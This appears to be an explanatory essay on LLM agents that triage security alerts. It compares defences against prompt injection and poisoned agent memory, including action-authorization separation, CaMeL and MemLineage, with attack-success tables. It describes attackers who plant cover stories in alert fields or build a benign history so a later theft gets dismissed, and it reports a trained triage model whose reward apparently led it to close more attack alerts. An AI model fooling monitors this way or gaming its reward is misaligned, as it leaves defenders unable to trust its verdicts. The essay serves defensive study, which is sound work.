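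A SOC that keeps exceptions to its detection rules already closes some alerts on the basis of history alone. Canale's software learned which rules fired on which accounts during harmless activity and then suppressed those alerts. False alarms fell from 4,310 to 62 a day, while the share of attacks detected fell from 69 to 60 percent. Few teams could give up such a large reduction in false alarms. But Canale's exceptions came from activity known to be harmless, and at a real company the software might learn some of them from an intruder's activity. The alert for the final theft would then be suppressed if the theft triggered the same rule on the same account.

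It therefore makes sense to let an agent close an alert based on history alone only if a mistake would do little damage, as with an alert about a printer that restarts every morning. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a similar rule for agents that use tools, in which a memory needs more authority to justify a riskier action.

Canale also tested letting a language model close any alert it judged harmless. Two models removed about 90 percent of the false alarms, but they also closed every alert for 31 to 44 percent of the attacks that the earlier stages had detected.

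The results were much better when a fixed policy first decided which alerts the model could close. Alerts with a risk score of 0.9 or more went straight to analysts, as did some rare and severe signals. The model could close the rest only if it stated a confidence of at least 0.9. In three simulated periods, the system detected 127 attacks, and 102 of them reached analysts regardless of what the model decided. Google's Gemini 4 passed on all of the other 25 and cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three further periods, it failed to pass on four attacks.

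The confidence limit is the weaker part of this policy. The small models that Canale trained for the same job output a confidence of 0.9 every time, so the limit never stopped them, and one of them failed against 15 of the 25 attacks. A clean record could also raise a model's confidence. The risk limit is harder to get around, as long as the clean record doesn't also lower the risk score.

These restrictions need not apply to history that makes an alert look worse. Microsoft's guide to teaching its triage agent gives six examples of well-written feedback, and all six describe what should make an email suspicious. One says that file-sharing emails should come only from a named provider. An attacker gains little from most feedback of this kind, although too much of it would make the agent escalate harmless email.

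### Checking the action instead of the record

Xu and colleagues, whose website attack first helped coding agents and then exploited them, proposed a defence that ignores the website's record. They call it action-authorization separation. Before the agent does anything on the company's list of sensitive operations, it has to make three checks:

- **Source:** Did the user or a system rule request this action, or has the user explicitly endorsed it in the current conversation?
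- **Necessity:** Is it impossible to finish the task safely without it?
- **Authorization:** Does the company's permission table allow this operation for whoever requested it? The table denies anything it doesn't list.

The agent may act only if all three answers are yes. Otherwise, it takes a safe route or reports that it cannot continue. In the workplace where the agent had installed a working connector, the request to load an extra package of rules failed all three checks. It came from an outside website, the connector had already delivered all the data, and the table gave outside websites no right to load rules. The five pages of good advice did not affect any of these answers.

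Xu and colleagues compared this with four existing ideas. An instruction hierarchy ranks outside content below the company's instructions. Verifiable credentials check names and identifiers against a trusted registry. CaMeL labels data by how much the agent may trust it, and StruQ separates instructions from retrieved facts.

| Defence | Attack success, Codex | Attack success, ZCode | Tasks completed, Codex | Tasks completed, ZCode |
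|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 67.9% | 94.6% | 92.9% |
| Instruction hierarchy | 12.5% | 17.9% | 83.9% | 69.6% |
| Verifiable credentials | 17.9% | 12.5% | 92.9% | 91.1% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 14.3% | 83.9% | 94.6% |
| StruQ | 8.9% | 21.4% | 80.4% | 94.6% |
| Action-authorization separation | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The result is impressive, but the test suited the defence. Xu and colleagues designed all 56 workplaces so that the agent could finish its task without the harmful action. The necessity check alone could therefore have rejected every attack. The test also doesn't show how the defence handles a sensitive action that the task requires. The agents received a ready-made permission table, which most companies would have to write themselves.

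All five defences ran as instructions in the agent's prompt, so the comparison is weak evidence about the original CaMeL, which enforces its rules in software outside the model. Because the new defence runs this way, it also relies on the agent to check itself honestly. Xu and colleagues report no attack designed against it, such as a page written to persuade the user to endorse the action or to argue that the safe route is broken.

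In triage, the equivalent is to apply the three checks to the activity that caused the alert. The agent determines whether anyone with the authority ordered it, whether the job needs it, and whether company policy allows it.

| Check | Where the agent looks | The customer database copy |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A work order in a system that the account cannot write to | No order exists |
| Necessity | The description of the account's job | The job doesn't require an outside copy |
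| Authorization | A list of which accounts may send which data where | No entry covers customer data and this domain |

The account would also fail these checks on the first night, when it copies only brochures, so the defender would not have to wait for the theft. The triage list takes a lot of work to draw up, but it can be stricter than the permissions the company's systems enforce, because a gap in the list only sends an alert to an analyst, whereas people don't get paid if a system wrongly blocks a payroll transfer.

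The agent has to look up the order itself, because an attacker can write a false one into the alert. Canale let a simulated attacker edit fields such as a program's command line or the stated reason for an action, see the verdict and try again. The edits that worked were cover stories, including a debugging tool that engineers had supposedly authorised and a ticket number cited as justification. Among attacks that a smaller Gemini model would otherwise have kept open, this attacker got 22 percent closed on the first attempt and 56 percent within eight attempts. The confidence and risk limits reduced the 56 percent to 30 percent.

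Xu and colleagues explain that the credentials defence let some attacks through because a registered identifier doesn't show that the company authorised the operation. Even if a ticket number is genuine, a triage agent should open the ticket and check that it covers the account, data and destination involved.

### A higher standard for closing than for escalating

How sure an agent should be before it closes an alert depends on what its mistakes cost. If reviewing a harmless alert costs *c* and missing an attack costs *L*, the agent should close the alert only when the probability of an attack is below

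*c* / (*c* + *L*).

If a missed attack costs 1,000 times as much as a review, the limit is about 0.1 percent. The 30 percent limit in the earlier example about counting harmless cases would make sense only if a missed attack cost little more than twice as much as a review. Few SOCs have enough analysts to work at 0.1 percent, but every SOC should at least know what its limit implies about the cost of a missed attack relative to a review.

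A model can also acquire a limit that nobody chose. Canale trained a small model with rewards for correct verdicts, and closing an alert turned out to earn the highest reward whenever the probability of an attack was below 40 percent. In all six training runs that left some types of attack out of the training data, the share of alerts about those types that the model closed rose from 36 percent to between 43 and 86 percent. Canale suspects that the reward caused the increase but could not test this directly.

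An October 2026 system called AIDA builds the unequal standard into the investigation. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) first tested five common ways of organising a language model's work. The benchmark has 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day scenario, 225 from attacks and 1,022 harmless. The model starts with one alert and has to search the surrounding logs for evidence.

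All five methods missed at least 40.4 percent of the attack alerts. They often treated a search that found nothing as a sign of safety. One method, which chooses each search based on the last result, dismissed 98.6 percent of attack alerts when its searches found nothing, compared with 30.3 percent when at least one search found something. Asking the model to review its own work made the results worse. One form of self-review corrected 16 wrong verdicts but changed 79 correct ones to wrong.

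AIDA divides the work among three language-model agents and a program that runs the searches. The Strategist decides what to look for and proposes a verdict, citing its evidence. The Adversary sees the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning, and challenges the verdict. The Judge then decides or asks for more evidence. It needs concrete evidence of an attack to escalate an alert. An empty search alone is not enough to dismiss one, because the Judge needs either evidence that positively explains the activity as harmless or an investigation complete enough to justify closing the alert.

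With the same model and the same search tools, AIDA missed 3.1 percent of the attack alerts, or 7 of 225. It made an average of 4.8 searches before dismissing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one. It sent 18.4 percent of alerts to analysts, close to the 18.0 percent that were attacks. The other methods sent 8.5 to 14.0 percent. Each alert cost about 11 cents and took 13 seconds.

The source of the improvement is less clear. The Judge correctly overturned 31 of the Strategist's verdicts, but all 31 were harmless alerts that the Strategist had decided to escalate, so the Judge reduced false alarms without catching any attacks the Strategist had missed. On a sample of 300 alerts, the Strategist alone did nearly as well as the full system, and the difference could be due to chance. Much of the gain may come from the Strategist's instructions, which treat dismissal as the riskier decision and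 an empty search as weak evidence.

The benchmark is also easier than it appears from the numbers. Two detection rules about failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught more attacks than AIDA did, with no false alarms. The agents didn't have this information, so their results still count. But a patient attacker deliberately triggers the same rule with both harmless and harmful activity.

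Only a few alerts in the benchmark resemble that problem. AIDA missed all three attack alerts whose log lines matched harmless ones in everything except the time and a process number. In a second scenario with more varied attacks, it caught 95 percent of the attack alerts in a set of 337 alerts, but only about 6 percent of that set were attacks.

An earned benign history could also meet AIDA's standard for dismissal. In an example from the paper, the Judge closes an alert about repeated logins partly because the account's recent history contains no failed attempts or links to an attack. That decision is correct, but the service account's history would look just as good. Thirty earlier copies that analysts found harmless might well count as a positive explanation for the next one.

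The standard should therefore also specify where the evidence comes from. A simple version would require at least one supporting fact that the account under investigation could not have produced. Tsegai and colleagues acknowledge that some alerts stay ambiguous without information about account roles, approved maintenance and change records, and they suggest giving AIDA tools to look these up. Against a patient attacker, such tools would probably help more than another round of argument about the same logs.

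### Who recorded an event, and who caused it?

To apply that rule, the agent has to know where each piece of evidence came from, which is difficult once a model has summarised the originals. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) describes how a history that authorises an action and one that doesn't can be summarised as the same stored sentence. The agent then takes the action in both cases.

*Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a system designed to preserve a record of where each memory entry came from. Each writer signs its entries with a secret key, and a permanent log makes later changes visible. The system also records which older entries the agent had read when it wrote a new one, and how strongly each of them influenced it. The new entry takes the least trusted label among the older entries whose influence exceeds a set threshold. If the agent summarises an outside web page,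 the summary is therefore still marked as untrusted months later. The agent may use it to answer questions, but a gate blocks sensitive actions that depend on it.

Ouyang and Hou ran three scripted attacks. One planted entries from an unregistered writer, one planted false experiences under the agent's own identity, and one relied on the agent to summarise outside text into its memory. All three succeeded without a defence. Signatures alone stopped only the first, and MemLineage stopped all three. Each attack was a fixed sequence that either worked or didn't, so these results show that the mechanism works, but not how often. In a small test with a live model, the attack succeeded in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage.

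The method depends on measuring influence correctly. With the threshold at 0.3, a summary carried no warning when an untrusted entry had an influence of 0.2, and the attack succeeded. Repeated summarising can also remove the warning. If the measured influence starts at 0.9 and falls by 30 percent with each new summary, it is about 0.22 at the fifth, which is below the threshold. Stricter settings stopped these attacks, but one that blocks any sensitive action based on a memory with no recorded origin also blocked a legitimate reminder the user had written.

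Even perfect labels would change little by themselves in the case of the stolen service account, because the records of the nightly copies are authentic and no outside text influenced them. These records mislead because the attacker chose what the company's sensors would detect.

The labels become useful if each entry also records who caused the event. A log of a file copy would name both the sensor that recorded it and the account that made the copy. MemLineage's rule could then pass the account's name on to every summary, so that "thirty harmless copies" would be marked as the account's own activity. The agent could give that summary less weight or count it as one piece of evidence. The simplest setting, which treats everything the agent read as fully influential, would be the safest here because any single night has little influence on a summary of thirty.

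*SAFE-Mem* (2026) has a similar rule: a claim has no more authority than its weakest source. It also warns against throwing records away, citing a finding by Cerruti and colleagues that withholding whole records can cut authorised use by up to 40 percentage points. For example, an account's own record is good evidence of when the account is usually active, even though it can't show that anyone approved a transfer.

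MemLineage can make this distinction for each detail of an action. In a bank transfer, it can let a trusted bill, but not an outside note, determine the recipient. Ouyang and Hou tested this on 13 actions that mixed trusted and untrusted material. None could be completed when every action involving untrusted material was blocked. Checking each detail separately allowed nine to be completed and still rejected all the attacker's values. A triage agent could similarly accept activity on past nights as an explanation for the hour of a copy but require a work order for its destination and contents.

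### A memory entry with limits

Suppose an analyst investigates the service account's first nightly copy and saves this note:

> Nightly file copies to an outside domain: authorised maintenance, no action needed.

A better entry would record what the approval covers:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Actor | The service account named in the alert |
| Tool | The company's standard administration tool |
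| Target | Files from the public downloads folder, sent to the one domain named in the alert |
| Purpose | Giving resellers brochures and old installers |
| Volume | Up to 150 MB a night |
| Approver | The account's owner, by phone on 3 March |
| End date | 31 March |

The approver field might stop the attack on the first night, since the owner never ordered the copies. The entry can exist only if the owner approves them by mistake, perhaps assuming that a colleague in sales arranged them. The table shows what happens in that case.

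| Later action by the attacker | Does the short note excuse it? | Does the full entry excuse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Copies 120 MB of brochures on 20 March | Yes | Yes |
| Copies the 400 MB customer database on 20 March | Yes | No: target and volume |
| Copies the database in three parts, on three nights | Yes | No: target |
| Sends brochures to a second outside domain | Yes | No: target |
| Uses a different tool | Yes | No: tool |
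| Uses a different stolen account | Yes | No: actor |
| Continues after the reseller programme closes | Yes | No: purpose |
| Copies more brochures on 20 April | Yes | No: end date |
| Moves customer records into the public folder, then sends 120 MB | Yes | Only the transfer, not the earlier read of the database |

Ordinary software can compare most of these fields with a new alert, so the agent doesn't have to judge whether the two are similar enough. Purpose is the exception, because someone has to know that the reseller programme has closed. The last row shows the most dangerous case, because the transfer matches the entry and only the earlier read reveals the theft.

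Storing permissions in separate fields helps only if the agent cannot rewrite those fields. Cerruti and colleagues compared this approach with storing permissions as ordinary text. When a model wrote the memory once from the full history, agents took about 1 percent of the unauthorised actions that others requested, with either format. When the model kept updating the memory as new messages arrived, the figure rose to 14.9 percent with text and 27.7 percent with fields.

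In one of their examples, a buyer had permission to order lunches and coffee from a supplier, and the approver later limited the permission to lunches. An accounting record then listed the supplier under "lunches and reception refreshments". The model copied that category into the permission, so the agent could order refreshments that nobody had approved. A closed alert could widen the service account's entry in the same way if the agent added each new folder or domain it encountered.

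Telling the model to record only permissions from an authorised approver didn't reliably prevent this. It halved the average error overall but nearly doubled the error in the cybersecurity tasks, from 10.5 to 20.4 percent. Rebuilding the memory from the full history after every three updates worked better, with an average error of 4.3 percent. A SOC would probably be safer if only a named person could change an approval and the agent's own closures were kept in a separate record.

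Microsoft's feedback page already lists who gave each piece of feedback, when, and about which alert, but the documented fields don't include an end date. If a company added one and had 1,000 approvals that each expired monthly, it would have 12,000 renewals a year, or 1,000 hours of work at five minutes each. Longer periods for low-risk approvals would reduce that work. Renewing them all with one click would save even more time, but the approver's name would no longer show that anyone had checked.
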